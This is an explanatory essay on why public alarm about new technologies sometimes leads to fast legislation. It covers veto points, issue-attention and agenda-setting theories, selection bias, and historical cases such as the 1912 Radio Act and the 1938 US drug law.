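# When public alarm about a new technology produces fast laws, and when it does not

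## What counts as a fast law, and why most laws are slow

Legislatures usually pass laws about a new technology, such as a drug, a reactor or a website, only after people have used it for years. Occasionally a disaster, a scandal or a public warning prompts them to pass, within months or even days, a bill they had ignored. At other times the public is just as alarmed, but no law passes. Political scientists, historians and lawyers have tried to explain the difference, mostly with American and European cases.

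Alarm about a new technology can be followed by a law within months or by no law at all, as two American episodes show. In July 1962 the *Washington Post* profiled Frances Kelsey, an official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) who had kept thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in Europe, off the American market. On 10 October President Kennedy signed amendments tightening the control of new drugs, which Congress had been debating for years, according to the University of Chicago Magazine. Recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, worried scientists and senators through much of the 1970s. By 1977 there was near-consensus that some federal law would come, according to the legal journal Environmental Law Reporter (1977), but none did. In both episodes people were alarmed and members of Congress had bills ready, so alarm cannot fully explain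 the difference.

### Where a bill can stop

Any member of the US House of Representatives or the Senate can introduce a bill, which then normally goes to a committee. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), each committee receives far more bills than it can look at in detail, and its chair decides which ones get a hearing or a markup. At a markup, members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. A bill that the chair ignores normally goes no further.

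In the House, majority party leaders largely decide which of the surviving bills reach the floor. For a bill with wide support, they can limit debate to 40 minutes and bar amendments, but the bill then needs two-thirds of those voting to pass. For a contested bill, the Rules Committee proposes terms of debate, and the bill can then pass by a simple majority. The majority party holds nine of the committee's thirteen seats, so when it is united it can move a bill through the House quickly.

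No Senate rule lets a simple majority end debate on a bill. Supporters must file a motion for cloture (a formal limit on debate) with 16 signatures, wait two days of session, and then win three-fifths of the Senate, usually 60 votes. The Senate can then consider the bill for up to 30 more hours before the final vote, which needs only a majority. In modern practice, the Senate typically needs three-fifths just to take up a bill. Senators can skip these steps by unanimous consent, but a single objection prevents that.

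Both chambers must then agree to identical text. The president has ten days, Sundays excluded, to sign or veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A bill can become law only during the two-year Congress in which it was introduced, so sponsors who run out of time must introduce a new bill and start over.

A veto point is a stage in lawmaking at which one person or body can stop a bill. By a simple count, an ordinary American bill must pass eleven. In each chamber, the committee chair, the committee's majority and the floor majority can each stop it, which makes six. The House leadership is the seventh. Forty-one senators can block a bill when it first comes up for debate and again when its supporters try to end debate, which makes nine. The last two are the chambers' agreement on a single text and the president's signature. Other counts are possible, and some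 of these stages can be bypassed. In 2025, The Independent reported, House members used a rarely invoked device, the discharge petition, to bring the Epstein Files Transparency Act to a vote over the Speaker's objections, and the Senate then passed it by unanimous consent.

Parliamentary systems in which one party holds a majority work differently. In Britain, for example, the government controls the timetable of the House of Commons. The usual intervals between stages of a bill add up to roughly a month in the Commons and six weeks in the House of Lords, according to the Institute for Government's *Fast-tracked legislation / emergency legislation*, but ministers can shorten them if a majority of MPs agrees. The government has no built-in majority in the Lords, and the House of Lords Library notes that a standing order of 1715 forbids taking two stages of a bill there on one day. Peers must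 agree to suspend the order for a bill to move faster, and they have often done so. After the Omagh bombing in Northern Ireland in 1998, Parliament passed a terrorism bill within two days of being recalled. The Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act, written to keep a steelworks in Scunthorpe running, was introduced and received royal assent on the same Saturday, 12 April 2025, according to Westminster Brief's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act*. The Constitution Society's *Anything but Ironclad* calls both the Saturday recall and the fast-tracking "highly abnormal".

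Britain has about three veto points: the cabinet, which decides whether a bill gets time in Parliament; a Commons majority that seldom defies the cabinet; and the Lords, who can delay most bills for about a year but cannot kill them. Even with so few veto points, a bill may not become law. A government that does not want it, or has other priorities, can leave it out of the timetable, and nobody else can easily put it back. An election can also stop a bill. The Tobacco and Vapes Bill had cross-party support in 2024 but fell when Parliament dissolved for a general election, and the next government later revived it.

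Tsebelis (1995) instead counts veto players, the individuals or collective bodies whose agreement any change requires. The United States has three (House, Senate, president) and a single-party British government has one. A coalition government has more, since each partner can refuse, so parliamentary systems are not always quick to legislate. Tsebelis's later book, *Veto Players*, argues that policy gets harder to change as the number of players rises and as the ideological distance between them grows. A disaster cannot remove a veto player, but the alarm it causes may temporarily bring the players' positions closer together, and a bill can then pass through eleven stages in weeks.

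Most bills in Congress never become law. From January 2025 to the end of August 2026, members introduced 15,983 bills and joint resolutions (which can also become law), according to the Congressional Record's *Interim Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026) and its later *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026). By 23 November 2026 the National Archives had listed 149 public laws from that Congress, with 72 from the first session in its *119th Congress* list and 77 from the second in *Public Laws*. That is fewer than one law for every hundred measures introduced. Many of the 149 are small and uncontested, such as one transferring a parcel of land at Fort Bragg to North Carolina for a veterans' home.

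The raw share of bills that become law makes Congress look slightly less productive than it is. Members often introduce the same proposal in both chambers, which inflates the number of bills, and leaders fold many bills into larger ones. The Fulcrum, an American news site, counted 196 bills enacted in 2025, including those folded into larger laws, while other outlets reported 61 laws. Even if the true share is triple the raw one, about 97% of bills still fail.

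The obstacles have also changed since 1962. Brookings' *Legislative Productivity in Congress and Workload* (2024) reports 885 public laws from 18,376 bills and joint resolutions in 1961–62, nearly 5 percent, and 362 from 15,234 in 2021–22, a little over 2 percent. The average public law grew from 2.3 pages to about 24. Senators attempted cloture four times in 1961–62 and 289 times in 2021–22, although the recent figure includes many votes on nominations. Cloture required two-thirds of those voting in 1962, a higher threshold than the three-fifths of all senators adopted in 1975. But senators rarely filibustered in 1962, so some of the difference in speed between old and recent cases comes from changes in the Senate rather than from the alarm or the technology.

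### Statutes, rules, orders and codes

Counting laws also leaves out much of what governments do when the public is frightened. A statute is a law that a legislature has passed, and it stays in force until the legislature changes it, a court strikes it down or it expires. An agency rule also binds people, but an agency can issue one only under a power that a statute has given it. An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch. The president can issue one in a day, and a successor can revoke it as quickly. A voluntary code is a set of standards that companies or researchers agree to follow and can abandon without legal penalty.

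For an official under pressure, the quickest response is often the one that needs the fewest people's consent, and that is seldom a statute. When recombinant DNA caused alarm, Congress passed no law, but the National Institutes of Health issued guidelines on laboratory containment for the research it funded, which were in effect a voluntary code for privately funded work. Someone who counts only statutes would record the episode as inaction.

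A law that passes quickly can take much longer to reach the people it governs, because an agency may first have to write the rules that carry it out. The 1962 drug law left much of the detail to the FDA, which, by its own chronology, announced the regulations on 20 June 1963, more than eight months after Kennedy signed the law. Congress can also act after an agency does, by passing a resolution whose only effect is to cancel the agency's rule. The Independent described much of the legislative output of 2025 as resolutions of this kind.

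### Measuring attention and speed

Salience is how much attention the public, the press and politicians give an issue at a given time, as distinct from what they think about it. If a large majority favoured stricter rules for a pesticide but hardly ever thought about pesticides, support would be high and salience low, and a committee chair with hundreds of bills to choose from would have little reason to pick the pesticide bill. Researchers usually measure salience by counting. In *During Disaster*, for instance, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) counted *New York Times* stories and *Congressional Record* entries on infectious diseases for each quarter from 1995 to 2020.

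Focusing events are a common source of sudden rises in salience. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term in 1984 and applied it to crises, disasters, powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences. Birkland (2018) argues that this was too broad. His 1997 definition covers events that are sudden and relatively rare, that do harm or reveal possible future harm, that concentrate the harm on a place or community, and that the public and policymakers learn of at virtually the same time. A near miss can therefore qualify, which matters for technologies whose worst accidents have not yet happened.

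Birkland also uses the term *potential* focusing events, because nobody can tell on the day how much attention an event will get or hold. DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, applied the definition to COVID-19 and concluded that the pandemic did not meet it, even though it took over the agendas of Congress and the press. The pandemic was not sudden, it did not surprise experts, and it was not confined to one place. They concede that the boundary is blurred, since a fast enough rise in cases can affect a government much as an explosion does.

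Speed is harder to pin down than attention because it depends on the starting point. Event-to-law time runs from the triggering event or news story to the law's enactment, bill-to-law time from the first serious bill on the matter, and warning-to-law time from the first credible public warning of the harm. An invented history of a law on home batteries shows how much these times can differ.

| Date | What happens |
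|---|---|
| March 2005 | An engineer publishes tests showing that the batteries can catch fire |
| January 2011 | A senator introduces the first serious bill; it dies in committee |
| October 2014 | A battery fire kills three people; Congress does nothing |
| 4 June 2019 | A battery fire in an apartment building kills forty |
| 2 September 2019 | The president signs a battery safety law |

A reporter writing that September would say that Congress acted in 90 days, which is correct by event-to-law time. The senator would say the same statute took eight years and eight months, and the engineer would say fourteen and a half years. The reporter's figure measures how quickly Congress moved once people were paying attention, the senator's measures how long it left a workable proposal unenacted, and the engineer's measures how long the public lived with a known danger.

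Even the 90-day figure depends on which event is counted as the trigger. The event-to-law time is nearly five years if the count starts from the October 2014 fire. Historians tend, understandably, to start from the last event before the law because it seems to have prompted it, but this makes legislatures look more responsive than they were. A law is usually called fast because its event-to-law time was short, but that description is of little use without the earlier events and the age of the bill.

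### Counting the events that led to nothing

The same habit causes a more serious error when applied to a whole set of laws. Suppose a researcher collects a dozen safety laws and looks for a crisis before each one. The researcher will nearly always find one, because accidents and scandals are common and "crisis" can be defined loosely. The researcher then concludes that crises produce laws, but the sample leaves out accidents that no law followed.

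A hypothetical example shows what a study of laws alone would miss. Take 500 cases, each covering one technology in one year. An accident happens in 100 of them, and a law follows in 10 of those. The 400 cases without an accident produce 2 laws. A researcher who looks only at the 12 laws finds that 10 of them, or 83 percent, followed an accident. Only the full set of 500 cases also shows that 90 percent of accidents led to no law, and that a law was still twenty times as likely after an accident (10 percent) as in a year without one (0.5 percent).

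Measures of speed have the same weakness when they leave out events that have not led to a law. Suppose two accidents lead to laws after three and nine months, and three others have led to none after ten years. The average time to a law is six months for the two that produced one, but the median for all five is more than ten years. Statisticians account for this by recording the three as having gone at least ten years without a law, rather than dropping them because they have no end date.

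*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) retested the arguments of three well-known studies in comparative politics that had picked their cases by outcome. When the cases were chosen without regard to outcome, the conclusions changed each time. *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) repeats an earlier complaint that the link between crises and regulation is a "commonplace assertion" which researchers have rarely examined. It suggests mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as crises that did not lead to much new regulation, and the Acid Rain Program of 1990 as regulation without a crisis. The volume itself covers oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes, mostly cases in which some change did follow. It acknowledges this, and it asks how rules change after a crisis rather than whether they do.

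Studying successes is a reasonable way to learn how a particular law passed. Collier and Mahoney, in *Insights and Pitfalls*, accept that selection bias is a concern even for case researchers who do not want to generalise, but they also find that critics often misjudge it because they are unclear about what a study is trying to explain and what it should compare. A history of one law can show who had the bill ready, who dropped an objection and when, but not how often a similar accident leads to a law.

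Each kind of evidence leaves something out. Theories of policy change identify conditions that might matter but don't show how much each one does. Histories of quick laws need to be compared with histories of stalled ones, or every feature of the successes will look like a cause. Comparing countries hit by the same shock is the best natural test of veto points, because the event is roughly the same while the institutions differ, though the few countries compared also differ in wealth, press and party politics. Statistical studies can include the quiet years and the forgotten accidents, but they rely on crude measures, such as the number of bills introduced, that may have little to do with whether a law passes. Polls, experiments and election results help show whether voters punish a legislature that does nothing. The record on digital technology and AI is the closest to present concerns,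 but many of its cases are unfinished, and a pending bill can't yet be counted as a success or a failure. The speed with which a law passed doesn't show how well it works, which can be judged only from the years after enactment.

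## Theories of how alarm turns into law

Legislators can consider only a small share of the proposals before them, and most theories of how alarm becomes law start from that limit. Scholars disagree about whether a disaster or scandal mainly changes what voters demand or mainly gives people who already had a bill a chance to pass it.

### Why attention rises and then falls

As Downs argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), American public attention rarely stays on one domestic problem for long, even when the problem is serious and nobody has solved it. Downs, an economist, called the pattern the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages:

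1. In the pre-problem stage the harm exists and some experts or interest groups are worried, but the public has not noticed. Conditions are usually worse at this point than they will be when the public does notice.
2. Dramatic events, or something else, suddenly alarm the public. People also become confident that society can fix the problem soon, partly because voters press politicians to say so.
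3. People gradually learn what a real solution would cost, both in money and in sacrifices by large groups.
4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and avoid the subject, and others are simply bored. By then a newer issue is usually alarming the public.
5. The problem lingers with little attention and occasional revivals. Agencies and programmes that the government set up during the alarm almost always survive.

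Attention falls once people see what a solution would require, because many harms come from things that benefit millions of people. Cars cause smog and congestion, for example, but drivers do not want to give them up. Downs accepted that a technical fix can sometimes remove a harm without requiring anything but money. Few people should therefore change their minds about a law that requires a cheap safety part, but a law that takes something from most voters has to pass before they realise it.

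Downs argued that only some problems go through the cycle. These tend to hurt a minority, usually under 15 percent of the population, through arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. They are also unexciting, or have become so. Downs noted that interest in the causes of city riots fell sharply once television stopped showing riots every night. Many hazards of new technology fit this description, since a product can injure a few of its users while serving the rest well, and accidents hold viewers' interest only for a while.

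Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, pointed out that Downs left it unclear whether the public realises the costs before or after the government has acted. If people learn the costs first, the alarm may fade without a law. If they learn them only when officials try to carry out a law, the alarm has already produced an agency with staff and a budget, which remains after people lose interest.

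To test the cycle, Peters and Hogwood coded 2,071 creations, replacements and abolitions of US federal organisations between March 1933 and July 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade of activity, which came during or just after the peak in public concern. In five areas, including defence, welfare and transport, activity averaged 66 percent more after the peak decade than before it, so the government did not return to its earlier neglect. But counts by decade cannot show whether a response took three months or three years.

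### Having a bill ready

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon tried to explain why Washington takes up some proposals and ignores others. He described three "streams" that run at the same time and largely separately, as Cairney and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple streams analysis* (2016). He rejected the textbook sequence, in which policymakers notice a problem, officials work out the options and policymakers pick the best one.

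In the problem stream, issues compete for attention. A disaster can push one to the front, but Kingdon thought the attention might not last unless the disaster reinforced a worry people already had. In the policy stream, congressional staff, officials, academics and interest groups draft proposals and pass them around for years, often with a different problem in mind. They trim or drop whatever looks unworkable, too expensive or unacceptable to the people who must approve it. In the politics stream, the national mood shifts, interest groups press their case and elections replace the people in charge.

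A policy window is a short period in which a problem, an available solution and favourable politics coincide, so that a law can pass. Somebody usually has to connect the three, and Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They have a proposal ready and push it when a window opens. Most windows close before anyone uses them, largely because attention moves on before a law can be drafted. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, therefore counts having a solution ready as one of the habits, because it is too late to start designing one after attention has arrived.

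On this account, an alarm produces a law only when a workable bill exists and the politics favours it, so most alarms would lead nowhere. Suppose that, for a typical hazard, the chance of a workable bill is one in five and the chance of favourable politics is one in four. If the two are independent, both will be in place for only one alarm in twenty (0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05). They are probably not fully independent, because an earlier accident may have prompted somebody to draft the bill and won over some of its opponents. The odds should therefore be better than one in twenty for a hazard that has caused accidents before. Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention may rise and last only when policymakers know that a solution exists.

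A policy window can close because the problem seems fixed, the crisis passes, a key person leaves, or no single proposal emerges, according to Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*. A measure short of a law can close the window by making the problem seem fixed, as the National Institutes of Health guidelines on recombinant DNA may have done. The prospect of a law also attracts people with other proposals, which in Congress they can attach to a bill that is already moving. These additions may bring the bill more supporters, but they also give it more potential opponents.

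### Long quiet and sudden change

Kingdon was mainly interested in the moment when an issue reaches the agenda. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), also tried to explain the decades in which little changes. They argued that a small group of officials, committee members and companies often controls an issue, helped by its favourable public image. They called this a policy monopoly. Critics who complain to the group get nowhere, and other politicians see no reason to interfere.

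The policy monopoly breaks when the technology's public image changes. Critics then take their case to a different committee, a court or a state government. Each new forum produces more unfavourable news, which draws in more politicians, who open more forums. Policy that had barely changed for decades then changes substantially within a few years.

Baumgartner and Jones's best-known example of a policy monopoly is American nuclear power. In the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission and a single congressional committee controlled the policy and worked closely with the industry, while the public associated atomic energy with progress. From the late 1960s critics raised doubts about safety before other committees, regulators and courts. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and the committee in 1977, before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, so a policy monopoly can collapse without a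 disaster.

In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), Jones and Baumgartner explained the same pattern through friction, meaning everything that makes it hard for an institution to change course, from limited attention to veto points. Friction holds back a response until the pressure is large, and then the response comes all at once. Suppose that pressure for a law grows by one unit a year, that Congress acts only when the total reaches ten, and that a disaster adds four. A disaster in year two brings the total to six, and nothing happens. The same disaster in year six brings it to ten, and a law passes, because more pressure had already built up.

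If the threshold were three instead of ten, Congress would pass smaller laws more often, and either disaster would be enough to trigger one. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* applies this reasoning across American national institutions by comparing Gallup polls on the country's most important problem with several measures of policy change. Its hypothesis is that policy follows public priorities more closely where friction is low. If so, public alarm should show up sooner in congressional hearings, which one committee can call, than in statutes, which both chambers must pass.

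### How repetition makes a risk seem larger

People judge how likely a harm is partly by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, argue that this heuristic can make alarm reinforce itself. A report makes an example easy to recall, people talk about it, and the talk makes it even easier to recall.

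Kuran and Sunstein describe an availability cascade, a spiral of alarm driven by two social processes. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a chemical may take others' worry as evidence that it is dangerous, and their own worry then becomes evidence for more people. In a reputational cascade, people who have doubts keep quiet or join in because they fear disapproval. Neither process requires anyone to be irrational, since taking a cue from others is sensible for a person with no better information.

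Kuran and Sunstein call people who set out to start a cascade "availability entrepreneurs". They attract public attention, while policy entrepreneurs offer a proposal, though one person can do both.

Their longest example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside a disused canal where a chemical company had buried more than 21,000 tons of waste. The canal overflowed in 1976. Early in 1978 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed that basements near the dump contained low levels of carcinogens but judged that these levels posed no threat. Lois Gibbs, a resident, went door to door, organised a petition and led a homeowners' association. In August the state's health commissioner declared an emergency, and President Carter did the same a few days later.

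Scientists who re-examined the data soon said that officials had overstated the danger, but the alarm kept growing. New studies presented to Congress in 1979 reported very high rates of miscarriage and disease. Other researchers discredited them two years later, but at the time anyone who questioned them risked being accused of joining a cover-up. In May 1980 the *New York Times* reported on its front page a leaked study of chromosome damage among residents, which also turned out to be flawed. Residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day Carter ordered the relocation of 700 more families. In polls, 80 percent of Americans wanted prompt federal action on abandoned waste sites. Congress passed the Superfund law that year, with $1.6 billion to clean up such sites.

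Kuran and Sunstein present Superfund as a quick response to a frightened public. But it became law in December 1980, 28 months after Carter's emergency declaration at Love Canal, so it was not especially fast. The EPA had also begun drafting an ambitious waste law before Love Canal drew publicity in 1978, as Kingdon would have expected. Kuran and Sunstein chose the case as an example of a costly mistake, so it cannot show how often campaigns to raise alarm fail to move Congress. They acknowledge that some of these campaigns do good by drawing attention to a neglected problem.

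The reputational part of the theory could explain how alarm gets a bill past the veto points. A committee chair who privately doubts a bill can normally bury it unnoticed, but during a cascade, burying it looks like indifference to sick children. The chair may still doubt the bill, but blocking it now carries a greater risk to the chair's reputation.

### Business influence and the public's attention

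Alarm also weakens business lobbies, according to the political scientist Pepper Culpepper. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) he studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, a subject few voters follow. He found that managers generally got the rules they wanted, whichever party governed. Legislators depended on the managers' expertise and had no votes to gain by challenging them. Reporters mostly repeated the managers' account of what was at stake.

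Business loses much of that advantage when the public pays close attention to an issue. A politician can then win votes by opposing business, and reporters look for other sources. Culpepper found that managers had a harder time getting their way on executive pay, which angers voters, than on takeover rules. He has since used survey experiments to test how news of business scandals affects opinion.

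The argument depends on salience and does not require public opinion to change. If Downs is also right that intense interest soon fades, an industry can often win by delaying. Its lobbyists may ask for a study, a longer comment period or a better bill next year, and by the time the delay ends, the politicians who wanted a law will have less to gain from it.

Under Culpepper's theory, a highly salient issue may still not produce a law, because business can lose influence and still have enough senators to sustain a filibuster. A law may also pass quickly when salience is low, if an industry wants it and nobody else is paying attention.

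### Tragedy or capture

Two older accounts of where regulation comes from disagree about whom it serves. In the tragedy account, a disaster reveals a harm that voters had ignored. Voters demand protection, politicians fear blame for another disaster, and the legislature restrains an industry that had been blocking regulation.

The economist George Stigler set out the capture account in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. If a rule keeping out new competitors gives each of ten firms $10 million a year and costs each of 100 million consumers $1, each firm has a strong reason to lobby for the rule, while consumers have little reason to oppose it. An industry that seems to suffer from a law may therefore have lobbied for it.

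Firms can also support a law to avoid worse ones. *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (Elliott, Ackerman and Millian, 1985) describes how American carmakers came to accept federal limits on exhaust emissions in the 1960s, when they faced the prospect of different standards in different states. One moderate national rule was cheaper for them than several strict state ones. Opponents can therefore become supporters without changing their view of the hazard, provided that the federal law overrides state laws.

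The tragedy and capture accounts are compatible if the disaster determines when a law passes and the industry determines much of what is in it. Carpenter and Sin (2007) examined both accounts in their history of the 1938 American drug law. One way to separate the two is to compare the bill before the disaster with the law after it. If the legislature strengthened the bill over the industry's objections, that favours the tragedy account. If large firms had already asked for the same provisions, or if the new requirements fall mainly on their smaller rivals, that favours capture. A rise in the regulated companies' share prices when the law passes also favours capture, because it suggests that investors expected the companies to gain.

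### Predictions that evidence can check

Taken together, the theories imply that a law will follow an event quickly under five conditions.

| Condition for a quick law | Why it should matter | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody has already drafted a bill | Drafting and bargaining take longer than attention lasts | Stalled cases had ready bills as often as quick ones |
| The harm has a visible victim and an undisputed cause | People recall and repeat a clear example, and opponents cannot blame something else | Diffuse or disputed harms lead to laws just as fast |
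| Opponents are few, divided or want a uniform rule | Fewer of the people who could block the bill have a reason to do so | Laws often pass quickly against a united industry |
| The remedy is narrow | Fewer groups lose anything, so the costs cause less resistance | Broad laws pass as fast as narrow ones after similar events |
| The vote comes before attention fades | Politicians still gain from acting, and lobbyists have less influence | Bills do equally well when they reach a vote after coverage has collapsed |

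The first condition is easy to meet if any bill counts, because members of Congress introduce so many that one probably exists for almost any hazard. Kingdon had in mind something more developed than a one-page bill from a single member. A fairer test is whether the bill had already had hearings or its sponsors had already bargained with the industry.

Love Canal complicates the second condition. Scientists disputed the cause of the residents' illnesses, and even whether the illness rate was unusual, but few people heard about the dispute. The speed of legislation depends on whether the public hears a dispute at the time, not on whether scientists later settle it. A researcher who relied on the later verdict would misclassify Love Canal.

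The last condition is nearly true by definition, because a quick law passes soon after the event, when attention is usually still high. To test whether attention itself matters, researchers need cases in which it fades at different rates. For instance, they could compare bills that reached a vote six months after an accident, some while newspapers were still covering it and others after they had stopped.

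### Disagreements and hindsight

The theories disagree about how broad a quick law is likely to be. Downs's reasoning suggests a narrow one, because people turn against a solution once they see that they will have to give something up for it. Baumgartner and Jones's theory suggests a broad one after a long period of neglect, because pressure that was ignored for years takes effect all at once. Superfund fits their theory better, since it was ambitious and expensive. Both theories could still be right if narrow laws pass after ordinary alarms and broad ones pass only after a policy monopoly has collapsed.

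The theories also differ on how much a missed vote matters. In Culpepper's argument it is a serious loss, because lobbyists regain their advantage as the public loses interest. In Kingdon's framework it is a setback, but the proposal survives and its supporters wait for another window. If the friction argument is right, an alarm that produced no law may still bring a later law closer. Birkland's studies of disasters and congressional agendas partly address this dispute, but a full test would have to follow the same issue through several alarms.

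A more basic weakness is that some of these theories explain events much better than they predict them. If a law passes, a historian can say that a policy window was open, and if it fails, that the politics was not ready. Kingdon himself thought major change was hard to predict. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 334 articles from 2014 to 2022 that applied his framework, but they accept the criticism that many such studies define and measure its concepts inconsistently. In response, they and others have proposed shared hypotheses for systematic testing.

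The theory of availability cascades is also hard to test, because a scare that died out after a week would probably not be called a cascade. Baumgartner and Jones can explain why long calm and abrupt change occur in the same system, but they cannot predict the year in which the calm will end. Capture theory is hard to refute if its defenders treat an industry's support for a bill as proof of capture and its opposition as a bluff. Downs fixed the order of the stages in his cycle but let their lengths vary, so the cycle does not predict when a vote will happen.

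Culpepper's theory is easier to test in advance because a researcher can count news stories and record what business wants before knowing who won. The other theories can be tested the same way if researchers choose their measurements first. For each accident, they would record which bills existed the day before, which companies opposed them and how much coverage followed, before checking whether a law had passed.

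## Disasters that were followed by a law within months

Accounts of how disasters lead to regulation tend to use the same American examples, such as the Radio Act of 1912, the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, the drug amendments of 1962 and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. A law passed in all four cases, so they cannot show how often disasters lead to laws. But the records of what Congress was considering before each disaster, and who opposed it, are good enough to show how much the disaster changed.

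### The Titanic and the Radio Act

Congress had already passed one radio law because of a shipwreck. When the liner Republic sank in 1909, a radio distress call saved 1,200 lives, according to the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *Congress Passes First American Radio Law*. The Wireless Ship Act of June 1910 then required large passenger steamers to carry a radio and a skilled operator. It did not require operators to hold a licence or to listen at all hours, and it gave distress calls no priority. It also did not allocate frequencies, so one transmitter could drown out another. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Wireless Ship Act of 1910* notes that these flaws prompted many bills before April 1912. Radio amateurs strongly disliked the idea of licensing, and none of the bills became law.

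The Titanic sank on 15 April 1912, killing about 1,500 people. According to Kovarik, a historian of communication, the radio operator of the Californian, about 20 miles away, tried to warn the Titanic about ice. The Titanic's operator was busy with passengers' messages and told him to shut up. The Californian's operator went to bed at 11:35 p.m., minutes before the collision, and nobody on his ship heard the distress calls. The next day's afternoon newspapers reported that everyone had been rescued.

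A Senate committee and the British Board of Trade both held inquiries within weeks of the Titanic's sinking. They blamed the captain for ignoring reports of icebergs and questioned radio operators at length. Six bills to give the government control over radio went before House and Senate committees. Congress combined parts of them in the Radio Act of 13 August 1912 and also amended the Wireless Ship Act of 1910. Radio operators now needed a federal licence and ships had to listen constantly for distress signals, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. The Radio Act also assigned frequencies, adopted SOS as the distress signal and penalised interference with emergency messages. Stations had to exchange messages whatever equipment the other station used, so the Marconi company could no longer tell its operators to ignore rival sets.

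Much of this was already under way. An international convention signed in Berlin in 1906 had set rules for ship radio. The United States did not ratify it at first, but by the spring of 1912 the Senate had done so, and several bills to bring American law into line with it were pending, according to a 1912 article on the website Early Radio History. Another international conference was due to open in London in June. Congress would probably have passed some radio law within a year or two even if the Titanic had not sunk.

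### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 Act

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 allowed the government to act against adulterated and mislabelled products but did not require anyone to test a drug for safety. A company could legally sell a poisonous medicine as long as the label was accurate. In 1933 Rexford Tugwell, an assistant secretary of agriculture, got President Roosevelt's permission to replace the law. Cavers, one of the drafters, described what followed in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, written a few months after the bill passed. Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced the first version on 12 June 1933 and later admitted that he had not read all of it beforehand.

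Opponents objected to different parts of the bill. Makers of patent medicines fought the FDA's power to seize a mislabelled product in many places at once. Apple growers, whose fruit carried traces of lead and arsenic from insecticide, wanted the courts to be able to overrule the government's limits on poisons. Magazine publishers disliked official quality grades for food, which threatened brand advertising. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which already policed advertising, lobbied to keep the FDA from doing so too. Both chambers had passed versions by June 1936, but the House then rejected a compromise on advertising by 190 votes to 70, and the bill died. The Senate passed Copeland's new version in March 1937, but the House did nothing with it for the rest of the year.

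Cavers thought that "some new law" was nearly always likely. Companies feared that if they defeated the bill, they would lose their customers' trust and face another campaign, so they tried to weaken it instead. They also faced little public pressure, because newspapers that depended on advertising barely covered the bill. The *New York Times* seems to have put it on the front page only once in five years.

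In September 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for bacterial infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its safety (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). The American Medical Association heard of the first deaths on 11 October and the FDA three days later. Nearly all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists searched for the bottles and recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. The rest killed 105 people, 34 of them children (The Scientist, *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*).

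The FDA could seize the drug only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", which is supposed to contain alcohol. It contained none, so the label was false. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal ground for the seizures.

Within weeks Copeland introduced a separate short bill to bar companies from selling any drug not generally recognised as safe until the secretary of agriculture, who then oversaw the FDA, found that it was not unsafe. Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky introduced a fuller version in the House. A House committee added it to the main bill, which Roosevelt signed on 25 June 1938. The maker of a new drug now had to submit its safety tests, ingredients, manufacturing methods and proposed label. If the government raised no objection within 60 days, which it could extend to 180, the company could sell the drug.

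### How officials framed the deaths

Carpenter and Sin's *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) uses the 1938 Act to examine the idea that tragedies lead to regulation. Carpenter continued the argument in *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA. He argues that the law resulted partly from how the FDA and its allies in Congress shaped people's understanding of the deaths to the agency's advantage.

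The first part of this was the choice of which victim to publicize. According to a review of the book in the magazine Asterisk, the deaths had received limited news coverage because most of those who died were African-American men, whom the press largely ignored. Sympathy grew after an official report drew attention to the death of a young white girl. Reason's review, *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, adds that Henry Wallace, the secretary of agriculture, circulated photographs of a six-year-old white victim. About a third of the dead were children, so the girl's age was not unusual, but officials had evidently picked a case that white legislators and readers would find hard to ignore.

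Officials also had to persuade people that the law was at fault. Massengill denied any responsibility, and most of the trade magazines quoted in the American Institute of the History of Pharmacy's *Sulfanilamide and the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* blamed either the manufacturer or the doctors who prescribed the drug. If the problem was one careless firm, a lawsuit might have been enough. Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, blamed the law, which had forced his inspectors to rely on a "technical and trivial charge of misbranding". He also listed other drugs that had killed or blinded patients, such as dinitrophenol, and predicted more deaths as long as companies could sell untested products. This was an argument for controlling all new drugs, and officials began to call for a "governmental licensing system".

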